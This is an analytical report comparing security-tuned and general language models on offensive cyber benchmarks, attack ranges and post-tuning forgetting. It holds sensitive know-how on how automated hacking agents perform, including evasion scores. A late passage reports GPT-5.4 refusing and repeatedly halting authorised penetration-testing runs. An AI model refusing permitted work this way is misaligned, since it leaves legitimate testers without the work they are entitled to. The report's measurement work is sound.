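Irregular's CyScenarioBench also shows a large gap between model generations on long attacks. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average and Sol in 27%, and Astra solved one scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved. Because there are only ten scenarios, the standard error of the 32-point gap could be as high as 21 points. Comparing the models scenario by scenario would probably reduce that error.

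Irregular also gave both models 22 shorter challenges. On single network-attack tasks, Astra succeeded every time and Sol 94% of the time, a much smaller gap than on the long scenarios. On evasion, or avoiding detection, they scored 52% and 51%. None of the institute's ranges described here penalizes an agent for setting off alarms, so the newer model's large gains on those ranges may overstate how much better it would be against a defended network.

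### Hackphyr and GPT-4 on the same networks

Hackphyr is one of the few specialized models tested on attacking the same multi-machine networks as both its base model and a frontier model of the time. Rigaki, Catania and Garcia (*Hackphyr*, 2024) fine-tuned it from Zephyr-7B, an open general model with seven billion parameters, because they wanted a model that a company could run in-house on one graphics card.

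The test environment, NetSecGame, is much simpler than a real network. The agent chooses among five kinds of action: scan a network, list a machine's services, look for data, take over a service, or send data out. Every valid action succeeds, so the agent never has to write a working exploit or fix a broken command. The game therefore mostly tests whether the agent can plan and keep track of what it has found.

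The goal is to find particular data and copy it to the attacker's server. This takes at least five steps on the two smaller networks and eight on the largest, which has three subnets. In half of the tests, an automated defender could end the game when it detected suspicious patterns, such as repeated actions. The table shows the percentage of games each agent won.

| Network | Hackphyr | Zephyr-7B (parent) | GPT-4 | Random choices |
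|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no defender | 94.0 | 30.5 | 100 | 41.0 |
| Medium, no defender | 89.1 | 23.7 | 100 | 31.2 |
| Three subnets, no defender | 50.3 | 1.8 | 82.4 | 4.9 |
| Small, defender | 59.8 | 3.0 | 83.3 | 3.8 |
| Medium, defender | 44.0 | 3.3 | 53.3 | 2.7 |
| Three subnets, defender | 23.3 | 0.6 | 36.4 | 0.1 |

Tuning improved performance enormously, but from a very low base. Without a defender, the parent model did worse than an agent that acted at random. The parent probably wasted many turns on invalid actions. Of the 1,641 training examples, 450 taught Hackphyr to produce valid actions, so part of what it learned was the rules of this game.

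GPT-4 won more games than Hackphyr on every network, including the small one, where Hackphyr had an advantage because some of its training examples came from GPT-4's successful moves there. The medium and three-subnet networks are fairer tests because they were new to Hackphyr.

GPT-4's scores are less precise than the planned design would give. Rigaki and colleagues planned 150 games per model, but GPT-4's 82.35% win rate on the three-subnet network can't come from 150 games. The smallest number of games that fits is 17, with 14 wins. Even with 17 games, its 32-point lead there would have a standard error of about 10 points, so GPT-4 was very probably better.

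A much narrower specialist did surprisingly well on familiar networks. Rigaki and colleagues trained a simple reinforcement learner, with no language model, for 50,000 games. It won 71% of games against the defender on the medium network, more than either GPT-4 or Hackphyr, but it won none on the three-subnet network. It also had an easier task than the language models, because its network addresses stayed the same from game to game.

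### Specialists on single machines

Two specialized models from 2025 were tested on AutoPenBench, where they ran real commands against real software, but only one target at a time. The benchmark has 33 tasks: 22 basic exercises and 11 that use published vulnerabilities.

*xOffense* (Phung, Le and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on walkthroughs of more than 1,000 practice machines, among other material. Its harness splits each attack into reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation, and passes a summary from one stage to the next. Kong and colleagues trained a much smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, first on over 500 expert walkthroughs and then in a live environment of capture-the-flag tasks.

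| | xOffense | Pentest-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 24 of 33 | 8 of 33 |
| Parent | 10 of 33 | 1 of 33 |
| Best general rival | 10 of 33 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 9 of 33 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| GPT-4o | 7 of 33 | 7 of 33 |

Both specialists clearly beat the models they were built from. xOffense leads by 42 points, with a standard error of 11. Pentest-R1 solved 8 tasks against 1, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than 3% of the time. But Pentest-R1 solved only one task fewer than Gemini 2.5 Flash and one more than GPT-4o, differences too small to distinguish the three models.

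Tuning may not have caused the whole xOffense gap. Phung and colleagues label the parent model's score "Base", which they seem to use for Llama runs without a special harness. If the Qwen parent also ran without the xOffense harness, the 14 extra tasks reflect both the training and the harness.

The harness matters on this benchmark. The untuned Qwen3-32B solved 10 tasks in Phung and colleagues' xOffense paper but only 3 or 4 in Kong and colleagues' tests, depending on whether it reasoned first. That difference is about as large as the improvement from Pentest-R1's training. Some of it may arise because Kong and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of three tries succeeded, while Phung and colleagues ran each task five times. The specialists' scores of 24 and 8 therefore can't be used to rank them against each other.

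The general models in the comparison were also weak by 2025 standards. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B were both released in 2024. Kong and colleagues did test Claude Opus 4, released three months before their paper, but it solved only 6 tasks and scored below GPT-4o, which suggests that the setup suited it badly.

The abstract of *xOffense* reports a subtask completion rate of 79.17%, which the paper compares with 69.05% for Llama 3.1 405B. The ten-point lead doesn't mean much because the rates have different denominators: the specialist completed 251 of 317 subtasks, and Llama completed 145 of 210.

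The same data allow a more useful comparison between the specialist and its parent, because both Qwen models have the same denominator. Among the subtasks that each model completed at least once in five runs, the specialist succeeded 77% of the time and its parent 44%. Tuning, perhaps with help from the harness, made the model both more capable and more consistent. In a long attack, consistency could matter more than knowing another technique.

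Kong and colleagues' training experiments support the same conclusion. After supervised fine-tuning on the walkthroughs, the model still solved only one task. Either stage of reinforcement learning alone raised the score to three, and the two together raised it to eight. In the live stage, the model could see its own commands fail and try something else, which it couldn't do with a written walkthrough.

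### Scores for plans and puzzles

Other specialist models have results on parts of the intrusion problem. In *Pen-Strategist*, Ginige, Marasinghe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to propose the next strategy in an attack. A separate, much smaller classifier then chooses the type of action and the tools. The training and test data come from 240 practice machines.

Most of the scores measure how good the plan is before anyone carries it out. The strategy model did 87% better than its baseline on held-out examples, and the classifier chose the right type of step 82.8% of the time. The reference answers come from published solutions, so a different plan that would also work may count as wrong. Security professionals who compared strategies from three models preferred the specialist's in 52.4% of cases, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and well above the one-third expected by chance.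 A plan they preferred could still fail when carried out.

In the one experiment that measures progress in an attack, Ginige and colleagues put the specialist inside PentestGPT, an existing harness, and reported 47.5% more completed subtasks on practice machines, ahead of GPT-5. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 20% to about 30% or from 60% to about 89%. Their paper reports the improvement on CTFKnow, a multiple-choice quiz about hacking puzzles, as 18% in the abstract but 28% in the list of contributions.

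Alias Robotics tested its own models on a broad collection of benchmarks, described in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025). The collection includes cyber-range exercises, but the clearest comparison with a general model is on 38 Cybench puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 46%, the company's alias1 solved 31% and its alias0 solved 14%. The 15-point gap between Claude and alias1 has a standard error of 11 points, but the result is still notable because the company had every reason to prefer the opposite.

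### Why the two groups seldom meet

None of the specialized models in this section has a published result on The Last Ones, Zero Energy or CyScenarioBench, and the general models that completed those ranges don't appear in the specialized models' tests. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), a review of research on AI intrusion agents, found that none of the work it covered used a specialized model. According to the review, this is because developers usually don't publish these models, and those they do publish often can't call tools, which an agent needs for almost everything it does.

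Some older general models appear in both sets of tests, which allows a rough indirect comparison. Pentest-R1 did about as well as GPT-4o on AutoPenBench and tied with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Cybench, at 15%. The institute ran both general models on The Last Ones, and neither completed it, although they had only 10 million tokens per attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored higher than alias1 on Cybench, also never completed the range. Pentest-R1 and alias1 would therefore probably not complete it either.

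This reasoning doesn't apply to xOffense, which solved more than three times as many AutoPenBench tasks as GPT-4o. It may be better at intrusion than the older general models on that range, but there is no evidence of how close it would come to Mythos Preview or Astra. Its model can read only 16,384 tokens at once, and the harness has to condense long outputs. That would be a serious handicap in an attack that produces millions of tokens.

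### Do long tasks favour general ability?

One argument for general models is that a lack of security knowledge isn't what usually stops an agent on a network, and that planning, memory and recovery, which improve with broad training and model size, matter more. There is fairly good evidence that knowledge isn't the usual obstacle. In an experiment on a realistic corporate network, described in the review above, models already knew enough to attack without reference material, but their results varied from run to run. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that models scored about 70% on security knowledge but only 20% to 40% in contests where they had to attack and defend at the same time.

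Hackphyr's results seem to support the second part as well. Without a defender, GPT-4's lead grew from 6 points on the small network to 11 on the medium one and 32 on the largest. With a defender, however, the lead was 24, 9 and 13 points, so it did not grow steadily with network size. The largest network differed from Hackphyr's training data in both layout and length, and either difference could explain the drop.

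GPT-4 is also far larger than Hackphyr, so its lead doesn't show that security tuning is a disadvantage on long tasks. Hackphyr did better than the model it was tuned from on every network. Whether this benefit shrinks on longer tasks depends on how it is measured. Without a defender, tuning raised the win rate by 64 percentage points on the small network and 49 on the largest, but the rate tripled on the small network and rose nearly thirtyfold on the largest.

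Long tasks seem to magnify differences in reliability, whatever their cause. Astra's 6-point lead over Sol on single network-attack tasks became a 32-point lead on long scenarios. If security tuning made a model more reliable at each step, a long range would magnify that gain too. Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Cyber was better than Astra at sustained work fits this explanation, as does the greater consistency of xOffense. The general models' success on ranges is therefore a strong reason to prefer today's frontier models to small specialists, but it is only weak evidence that tuning a frontier model would be useless.

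A fair test would put a frontier model and its security variant on the same long range. Zero Energy is too easy, at least as the institute ran it, because Astra succeeded in every completed run, so a better model could not have scored higher. A range with active defenders would leave more room for improvement. GPT-4's win rate on Hackphyr's largest network fell from 82% to 36% when a defender was present. Alias Robotics, which also sells automated defence, reports in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* that its defender cut attackers' success to between 0% and 55%. The institute plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, where an agent would have to avoid detection as well as reach its target.

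## What narrow tuning costs in general reasoning and tool use

Long attacks require planning, memory and error recovery. These are general skills, and a specialized model gets most of them from the general model it was tuned from. Further training on security material can weaken them, an effect researchers call forgetting. If forgetting is severe enough, the specialized model can answer security questions better than the original and still be a worse agent.

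### How training on one subject damages others

A language model uses the same weights to explain a vulnerability, solve an equation and write a tool call in the right format. Each step of security training adjusts those weights to reduce the model's error on a batch of security examples, which also changes how the model handles other tasks. The training objective doesn't include errors in mathematics or tool calls, so training doesn't correct those errors if they grow.

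Let $L_S$ be the model's error on security data, $L_G$ its error on general tasks and $\eta$ the size of the step. A small step changes the general error by about

$$\Delta L_G\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_G\cdot\nabla L_S$$

Each gradient ($\nabla$) points in the direction where that error rises fastest. Security training improves general ability if the two gradients point roughly the same way and reduces it if they conflict.

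The measured loss is the score after tuning minus the score before, on tests unrelated to security, so −3 means the model lost three points. The "before" score has to come from the exact model the specialist was tuned from.

### Foundation-Sec-8B and its successors

Kassianik and colleagues compared Cisco's first specialist model, Foundation-Sec-8B (April 2025), with its parent, Llama 3.1-8B, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. The parent scored 61.7% and the specialist 59.3%, a loss of 2.4 points. *RedSage* later repeated the comparison in its own setup and found a loss of 2.7 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so neither loss is likely to be due to chance.

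*RedSage* also reports results for other subjects. The Cisco model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.1% to 46.2%, which could be due to chance on a test of about 1,300 problems. Its average over six general tests fell by only 0.9 points. Cisco kept only security documents in the training data, so these results give a rough estimate of how much general ability a small model loses after five billion tokens of training without general text to protect it.

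Foundation-Sec-8B only continues text and can't hold a conversation. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, trained it to follow instructions and compared the result with Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta made from the same original model. Cisco's conversational training differed from Meta's, so the gap between the two models reflects that difference as well as the security tuning.

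The same test included Llama-Primus, a specialist model that the security company Trend Micro built from Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct itself, so the two can be compared as the same model before and after tuning.

| Test | Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Llama-Primus-Base | Llama-Primus-Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.9 | 60.2 | 65.0 | 66.0 |
| Reasoning (BigBenchHard) | 72.5 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 71.8 |
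| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.5 | 81.7 | 78.3 | 80.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 42.5 | 41.1 | 32.7 | 37.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 79.1 | 81.1 | 68.6 | 73.8 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 86.4 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 87.4 |
| Preferred answers (AlpacaEval 2) | 24.5 | 35.5 | 11.5 | 16.1 |

Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct scores lower than its sibling on MMLU but has a much higher win rate on AlpacaEval, which uses a judge model to compare answers. The size of the MMLU gap is uncertain. Weerawardhena and colleagues found 7.7 points, *RedSage* found 3.2, and a later Cisco paper found 3.8. The choice of test setup can therefore change the gap by 4.5 points, which is more than the whole loss measured for the base model, Foundation-Sec-8B.

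Llama-Primus-Base's scores fell on all seven tests, by only 2.9 points on general knowledge but by 10.5 on following instructions and 9.8 on competition mathematics. *RedSage* reported a similar drop in instruction following, of 8.9 points. This pattern makes sense because raw security text contains many facts but few instructions to follow, so training a finished conversational model on it mostly damages the abilities that conversational training added.

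Yang and colleagues at Cisco report that specialization did not compromise the general performance of their reasoning model (January 2026), which beats Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on six of ten general tests. Its AlpacaEval win rate is 62.6%, compared with Llama's 25.4%. But it scores 43.3% on competition mathematics, below Llama's 47.9%, even though it reasons at length before answering and about a third of its two million fine-tuning examples were mathematics and coding problems. Training a model to reason usually improves its mathematics substantially, so this result may hide some forgetting. Yang and colleagues say the reasoning model matches or exceeds Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct on eight of the ten tests, but it scores higher on only four.

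### What the specialists gained in exchange

The usual measures of security knowledge are the record-matching exercise described earlier and a multiple-choice quiz, both from the threat intelligence test CTIBench. Each row below compares a specialist model with a general one in the same test setup, but scores from different rows aren't directly comparable.

| Specialist | Record matching | Quiz | General model | Record matching | Quiz |
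|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Primus-Merged (February 2025) | 66.6 | 64.3 | GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 65.5 | 67.2 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B (April 2025) | 72.0 | 66.2 | GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 65.9 | 67.0 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct (August 2025) | 69.2 | 64.4 | GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 65.5 | 67.2 |
| CyberPal 2.0-20B (October 2025) | 87.4 | 75.7 | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 80.0 | 69.4 |
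| RedSage-8B-Ins (January 2026) | 76.7 | 70.6 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning (January 2026) | 75.3 | 69.1 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 72.8 | 81.9 |

All six specialists lead on record matching, although the two leads over GPT-5 are small enough to be due to chance on a test of 1,000 records. Only CyberPal leads on the quiz, and it is compared with an open model rather than a frontier one. The gains are mostly in one skill that the training data covers heavily.

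The gains look narrower still against a newer general model of the same size. Yang and colleagues included Qwen3-8B, which has no security tuning. It beat Cisco's reasoning specialist on five of the ten security tests, including SecBench, where it scored 83.5% to the specialist's 72.5%. The specialist led on record matching, 75.3% to 54.2%.

### Tuning a base model or a finished one

*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2025) describes how IBM researchers built CyberPal 2.0, a family of four specialist models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. The researchers tested the models only on security tasks, so most of their results can't show whether tuning weakened the models' general abilities. But they also ran a small experiment on where to start tuning.

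Levi and colleagues gave the same security training to two forms of Qwen3-8B, the raw base model and the finished one that can hold conversations and follow instructions:

| Model | CTIBench quiz | Record matching | SecEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished Qwen3-8B, no security tuning | 63.1 | 63.3 | 56.2 | 60.9 |
| Security tuning of the finished model | 68.9 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 66.5 |
| Security tuning of the base model | 75.2 | 86.0 | 66.9 | 76.0 |

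The average gain was 15.2 points from the base model and 5.6 from the finished one, a ratio of 2.7, as the paper reports. But record matching accounts for nearly three-quarters of the difference, and without it the ratio falls to about 1.5.

The baseline has the same flaw as in the smaller MiST model's comparison, because Levi and colleagues measured both gains from the finished model, although only one of the two specialists was built from it. *RedSage* reports scores for both untuned forms on the same three tests, with the base model averaging 69.3% and the finished one 60.7%. The comparison is rough because the base model's prompts each included five worked examples and the finished model's included none. If the gap was similar in IBM's setup, though, the specialist built from the base model gained about 7 points over that model rather than 15.

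IBM's largest specialist is a further reason for doubt. IBM tuned it from gpt-oss-20b, a finished model, because OpenAI never released the base version. Tuning still raised the model's average on these three tests by 11.6 points, so this training can improve a finished model a lot, at least when the model is larger and comes from another developer.

Levi and colleagues describe their experiment as limited in scope. Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) are less careful in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration*, where they repeat the 2.7 figure as having direct implications for how to adapt models to a domain.

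Even if the advantage of starting from a base model is real, the developer has to teach conversation and tool calling from scratch alongside security, because a base model has little skill in either. Cisco used two million examples for this, most of them unrelated to security. A developer with only security data would do better to start from the finished model, accept a smaller gain in security knowledge and try to preserve the model's existing skills.

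IBM's results on secure coding show what can go missing. Levi and colleagues measured how often each model avoided insecure patterns when writing code. All four security specialists did worse than the corresponding finished general model:

| Size | General model | CyberPal 2.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 79.5% | 71.6% | −7.8 |
| 8B | 79.6% | 70.9% | −8.6 |
| 14B | 76.0% | 69.8% | −6.2 |
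| 20B | 69.4% | 65.9% | −3.5 |

Only the 20B row measures forgetting in the strict sense, because the other three specialists started from base models and never had Qwen's later training, which may have taught safer coding habits. Either way, the practical result is undesirable in a security product.

### Broken tool calls

None of the Foundation-Sec, CyberPal or *RedSage* papers compares scores before and after tuning on function calling, the ability to request a tool with the right name and arguments in the right format. This is the biggest gap in the evidence. The review of intrusion agents in the previous section found that published security models often lack this ability, but it didn't compare them with the general models they were tuned from.

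The TrustedSec tests don't answer the question either, because none of the models tested was security-tuned. In *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, McGrath (2026) tested six open models from Google, Alibaba, Mistral and NVIDIA for TrustedSec, a security consultancy. Each model attacked a deliberately vulnerable practice website using two tools, one for sending web requests and one for encoding text. McGrath ran each of eight tasks 100 times per model, for 4,800 runs in total, with a limit of 5 or 10 turns.

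The models passed between 85.4% and 98.5% of their runs. Only seven runs ended in an error, such as a malformed tool call or a lost connection, and nearly all the other failures came from running out of turns. The error count may understate how often models failed to call tools correctly, because the harness reminded any model that replied in prose to use a tool. A model could waste several turns this way without an error appearing in the results.

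McGrath had already dropped three other general models because they couldn't produce reliable tool calls. One was gpt-oss-20b, the parent of IBM's largest specialist, so if that specialist also failed at tool calls in this setup, its security tuning would not necessarily be the cause. Qwen3-32B, the parent of xOffense, had the lowest pass rate among the six and tended to repeat a failing approach. Security tuning can even help with this weakness, as *Cyber-Zero* found when its specialists were trained on transcripts of agents at work.

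The tests also show that quiz scores are a poor substitute for tests of tool use. Qwen3-Coder could correctly describe a common access-control attack but carried it out in only 57% of runs, while the other five models succeeded in 90% or more. Models with security training can also understand an attack but fail to carry it out.

DeepHat, an open model tuned for offensive security, provides the closest thing to direct evidence of a formatting failure in a specialist model. It scored 80.8 out of 100 for rating the severity of vulnerabilities in Cisco's August 2025 tests, but only 4.5 in Cisco's January 2026 tests, which required the answer on the last line of the response. Yang and colleagues explain that DeepHat often ignored this instruction, while every other model followed it. A model that can't reliably put an answer on the last line is likely to have trouble with tool calls too. But Cisco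 didn't test DeepHat's parent, a coding model from the Qwen2.5 family, so the fault may have existed before the security tuning.

Shaikh and colleagues tested Foundation-Sec and DeepHat as attackers in a simulated company network with automated defenders, and the models compromised it only to a limited degree. The general models also failed to sustain multi-stage attacks when working alone, so this result isn't evidence that narrow tuning made the specialized models forget general skills.

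### Mixing in general data

The simplest protection is to keep some general material in the training data. If a share $\alpha$ of each batch is general, the change in general error becomes

$$\Delta L_G\approx-\eta\left[(1-\alpha)\,\nabla L_G\cdot\nabla L_S+\alpha\lVert\nabla L_G\rVert^2\right]$$

The last term always reduces the general error, so it can offset the damage from the security examples. It protects only the abilities that the general data covers, so training on encyclopedia pages won't preserve a model's ability to call tools.

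*RedSage* added educational web pages to its main security corpus at a ratio of 30%. After training on this mix, the model scored 78.6% on MMLU, compared with 78.7% for its parent, Qwen3-8B-Base. A second stage used a much smaller collection of hand-picked security sources, apparently with no general text, and MMLU fell to 77.8%. We would expect this pattern if the general text helped preserve general knowledge, but no version of the model was trained on the main security corpus without it.

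The protection was uneven. During the first stage, *RedSage* lost 5.8 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. By the end of both stages, its average over six general tests had fallen 1.6 points, compared with 0.9 for Foundation-Sec-8B, which had no such protection. A stable MMLU score is therefore not enough to rule out forgetting. The two models started from different base models and used different training settings, so the comparison doesn't show that mixing made things worse.

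General data made a clearer difference in the conversational training that followed. The team combined 266,000 security conversations with a broad public collection that included planning, scripting and tool use, then trained the model on general human preferences. The final specialist model averaged 72.8% on the same six tests, two points above its parent model. The prompts differed between the two models, but the scores show no sign of a lasting overall loss.

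The paper's claim is more favorable to the specialist because it compares it with other finished models. The specialist leads the finished Qwen3-8B by 8.4 points over seven tests, and about two-fifths of that lead comes from HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings to short passages. The finished Qwen model scored 56.7% on HellaSwag, while its base version scored 79.6%. General post-training can evidently lower a model's scores too, or at least make it worse at a particular test format.

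General training can also make a model forget some of the security skills it has just learned. In *RedSage*, the final round of general preference training raised instruction following from 80.0% to 83.4% but lowered record matching, one of those security skills, from 76.7% to 70.6%. Developers who add general data late in training therefore need to retest security skills afterwards.

### Adapters, merging and reinforcement learning

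A low-rank adapter leaves the parent's weights untouched and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and columns, the adapter is the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If the thin side of each of an adapter's two matrices has 16 entries, the adapter has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix it modifies. This limits how training can change the model, and removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. The best-known measurement of the effect comes from outside security. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on code and mathematics. Adapters preserved more of the models' other abilities than full training did, but the models usually learned less of the new subject. *RedSage* reports better security results after tuning Qwen3-32B with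 an adapter, but its main comparison on general tests omits the tuned version.

Merging combines the weights of a specialist with those of a general model from the same family, often by averaging them. The merged model can keep much of the specialist's skill while recovering some of the general ability lost in tuning. Trend Micro merged its specialist with Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct to make Llama-Primus-Merged.

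Merging appears to have recovered about half of what the model had lost, based on figures from Weerawardhena and colleagues. Instruction following rose from 68.6% to 73.8%, against 79.1% for the original, and competition mathematics recovered 4.6 of the 9.8 lost points. The security gains survived, with record matching improving from 63.9% to 66.6% and the quiz score slipping from 65.2% to 64.3%. Some of the recovery may come from 835 worked examples that Trend Micro used to teach the model to follow instructions again. The merged model still scored 4 to 6 points below its parent on instruction following in three separate test setups.

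On-policy reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts, is another possible remedy. *RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal at MIT, compared it with supervised fine-tuning on tasks outside security, including mathematics, science questions and tool use. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The loss depended mainly on how far the tuned model's answers to the new task had diverged from the original model's.

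A simplified example shows why the methods differ. Suppose a model has two correct ways to answer a question, and it uses the first 30% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning mostly samples the first and makes it more likely. Supervised training on another author's answers may teach the model to use the second. If training makes one answer certain, a common measure of divergence from the original model is $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is that answer's original probability. The divergence is 1.2 for the first answer and 6.9 for the second.

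On this account, forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from the original, rather than on whether the training uses reinforcement learning. In a small artificial task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model trained with supervised learning could forget as little as one trained with reinforcement learning if the training examples were chosen to stay close to the original model's behaviour.

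Security developers have only partly followed this approach. During reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues penalized Cisco's reasoning model for diverging from its state after supervised fine-tuning, so the penalty couldn't restore anything lost in the two earlier rounds of training. Cantina's apex-flash-1 learned from its own attempts, so it should have forgotten less than a specialist trained by imitation, but its published test contains only security tasks.

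### Whether the loss is inherent

The evidence suggests that narrow tuning does not have to reduce general ability. *RedSage* scored slightly higher than its parent model on general tests, and Llama-Primus-Merged recovered about half of its lost general performance while keeping its security gains. Among the largest models, GPT-6 Cyber shows no evident loss on long tasks compared with GPT-6 Astra. Forgetting seems to be the normal result of training that does nothing to prevent it, and supervised training on unfamiliar text is the kind of training most likely to cause it.

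The role of model size is less clear. A larger model plausibly has more room to learn new skills without losing existing abilities, and IBM's secure-coding deficit was smallest for its largest model. But that model also had a different parent model and started from a finished version. Nearly all the clean before-and-after results come from eight-billion-parameter models, so the effects of size and training method are hard to separate.

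A larger model isn't guaranteed to avoid the costs of narrow tuning either. Yang and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama-Primus model that scored 23.9 out of 100 at rating severity, while Llama 3.3-70B, a general model of the same size but not the one it was built from, scored 84.1. General models can also produce odd results like this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 28.2% at identifying attack techniques, while the smaller gpt-oss model scored 47.8%. To settle whether size helps, researchers would need to give models of several sizes the same security training and test their mathematics, instruction following and tool calls before and after.

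For a buyer, the parent model's limits usually matter more than the abilities lost in tuning. The final *RedSage* model trails GPT-5 by about 5 points on security tests and 17 on general ones. Its parent model was also far behind GPT-5 on general tests, so even preventing all forgetting during tuning would have closed little of that gap.

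## Vendor systems and discoveries in real software

Security companies often claim that their specialized systems beat frontier models. In most cases, the system is a harness the company built around ordinary general models. Its results may be a good reason to buy the product, but they are not evidence that security training improves a model. One vendor's paper concludes that cybersecurity needs specialist models, although it varies both the harness and the model.

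### One general agent in four harnesses

Besides their function-level test, Dahiya and colleagues built five web applications (a marketplace, a project-management tool, an API service, a product catalogue and a bank) with 118 known flaws in total. An agent attacks each application from outside, with valid user accounts but no source code.

The main table reports runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in four setups:

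- With a plain prompt, the agent gets the application's address and an instruction to look for flaws. It can run commands, edit files and send web requests.
- With security tools, it also gets a browser it can control and Burp Suite, a program that testers use to inspect and replay web traffic.
- With testing procedures, a separate agent for each family of flaws follows a professional tester's routine, using the same tools. It works through the application's addresses in order, keeps track of which user it is logged in as, and compares responses before reporting anything.
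- With fixed confirmation, 18 agents follow similar routines in parallel without the extra tools, and ordinary program code decides whether each finding is real.

| Setup | Mercury (32) | TeamLedger (21) | GraphQL (45) | ProductWeb (13) | BankWeb (7) | All (118) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 17 (14%) |
| Security tools | 4 | 6 | 18 | 5 | 3 | 36 (31%) |
| Testing procedures | 22 | 15 | 32 | 9 | 5 | 83 (70%) |
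| Fixed confirmation | 18 | 12 | 27 | 7 | 4 | 68 (58%) |

Written procedures raised the total from 36 to 83 without any specialist model. The paper is inconsistent about the last row, though this doesn't affect the 83. The text lists the company's own specialist as the main model in the fixed-confirmation runs, while the table's caption attributes them to Claude Code.

The totals in the last column are sums of the published rows, and two of them don't match the abstract. The abstract puts frontier models' coverage at 4–8% with a plain prompt and 10–19% with security tools, but the totals come to 14% and 31%. The upper ends of the abstract's ranges match the first two applications alone, where Claude Code found 4 of 53 flaws with a plain prompt and 10 with security tools. The claimed fourfold gain from procedures also fits those two applications, at 37 flaws against 10, but the gain over all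 five is 2.3-fold. Perhaps the team wrote the abstract before finishing the other three applications.

Extra effort could explain part of the gain, since a team of dedicated agents gets more chances than a single one, but it probably can't explain all of it. Dahiya and colleagues report that the fixed-confirmation setup cost $3–5 and took about 15 minutes per application, while the frontier-model approaches cost $15–30 and took up to an hour. The cheaper setup still found four times as many flaws as the plain prompt.

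A harness can also overfit its test. The same team wrote both the applications and the procedures. On Mercury and TeamLedger, the fixed-confirmation setup found all 30 listed flaws in a few families and none of the 23 in the others. Its performance on another team's application may depend heavily on whether the flaws there belong to families it handles.

### What remains of the case for a specialist

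The paper concludes that the main factor is methodology rather than scale, but its results show that the choice of model also matters a good deal. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Claude Code, the testing-procedures harness found 48 flaws instead of 83 and raised 45 false alarms. Gemini found more flaws than Claude in the two smallest applications (18 of 20, against 14) but far fewer in the three larger ones (30 of 98, against 69). Dahiya and colleagues observed that Gemini lost track of the task in long runs and began testing at random. Changing the general model made a difference of 35 flaws, compared with 47 for adding the procedures.

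The team's own specialist, an 80-billion-parameter model tuned for attack, found a "similar" number of flaws to Claude in the fixed-confirmation harness, but the team gives no figure. The specialist may have had an advantage, because the team generated some of its training transcripts from "benchmark targets", apparently these same applications. This result is therefore weak support for specialist models.

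The most convincing remaining argument for the specialist is that a general model may refuse the work. GPT-5.4 refused in two or three runs out of five and kept halting the structured workflow, so the team couldn't complete those runs. But Claude Code and Gemini completed the workflow, and vetted access can often solve the problem without a new model. Self-hosting is another sound reason, since the specialist runs on a single graphics processor in the customer's own building, though any open general model of that size could do the same.

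On the function-level test, the specialist led in precision, but its advantage over the best frontier model was within sampling error. Dahiya and colleagues also report finding more than 100 previously unknown flaws in open-source projects such as Kubernetes Dashboard. They credit their "approach" and don't name any model that searched the same code for comparison.

They also argue that the internet lacks complete records of security testing, especially of the many failed attempts before a success, and that training a specialist on such records would improve it. This is plausible, and Pentest-R1's gains from live practice give it some support. Testing it would require one more row in the table, with the specialist and its untuned 80-billion-parameter parent run in the same harness.

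### TrendAI's lead on CyberGym

TrendAI, the business-security arm of Trend Micro, which also built the Llama-Primus specialists, reports the most striking score for a vendor system. According to its *Ranked First on CyberGym*, TrendAI's AESIR system solved 97% of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks in August 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. With so many tasks, the standard error of AESIR's 12.5-point lead over Sol is about one point, so the lead is not due to chance.

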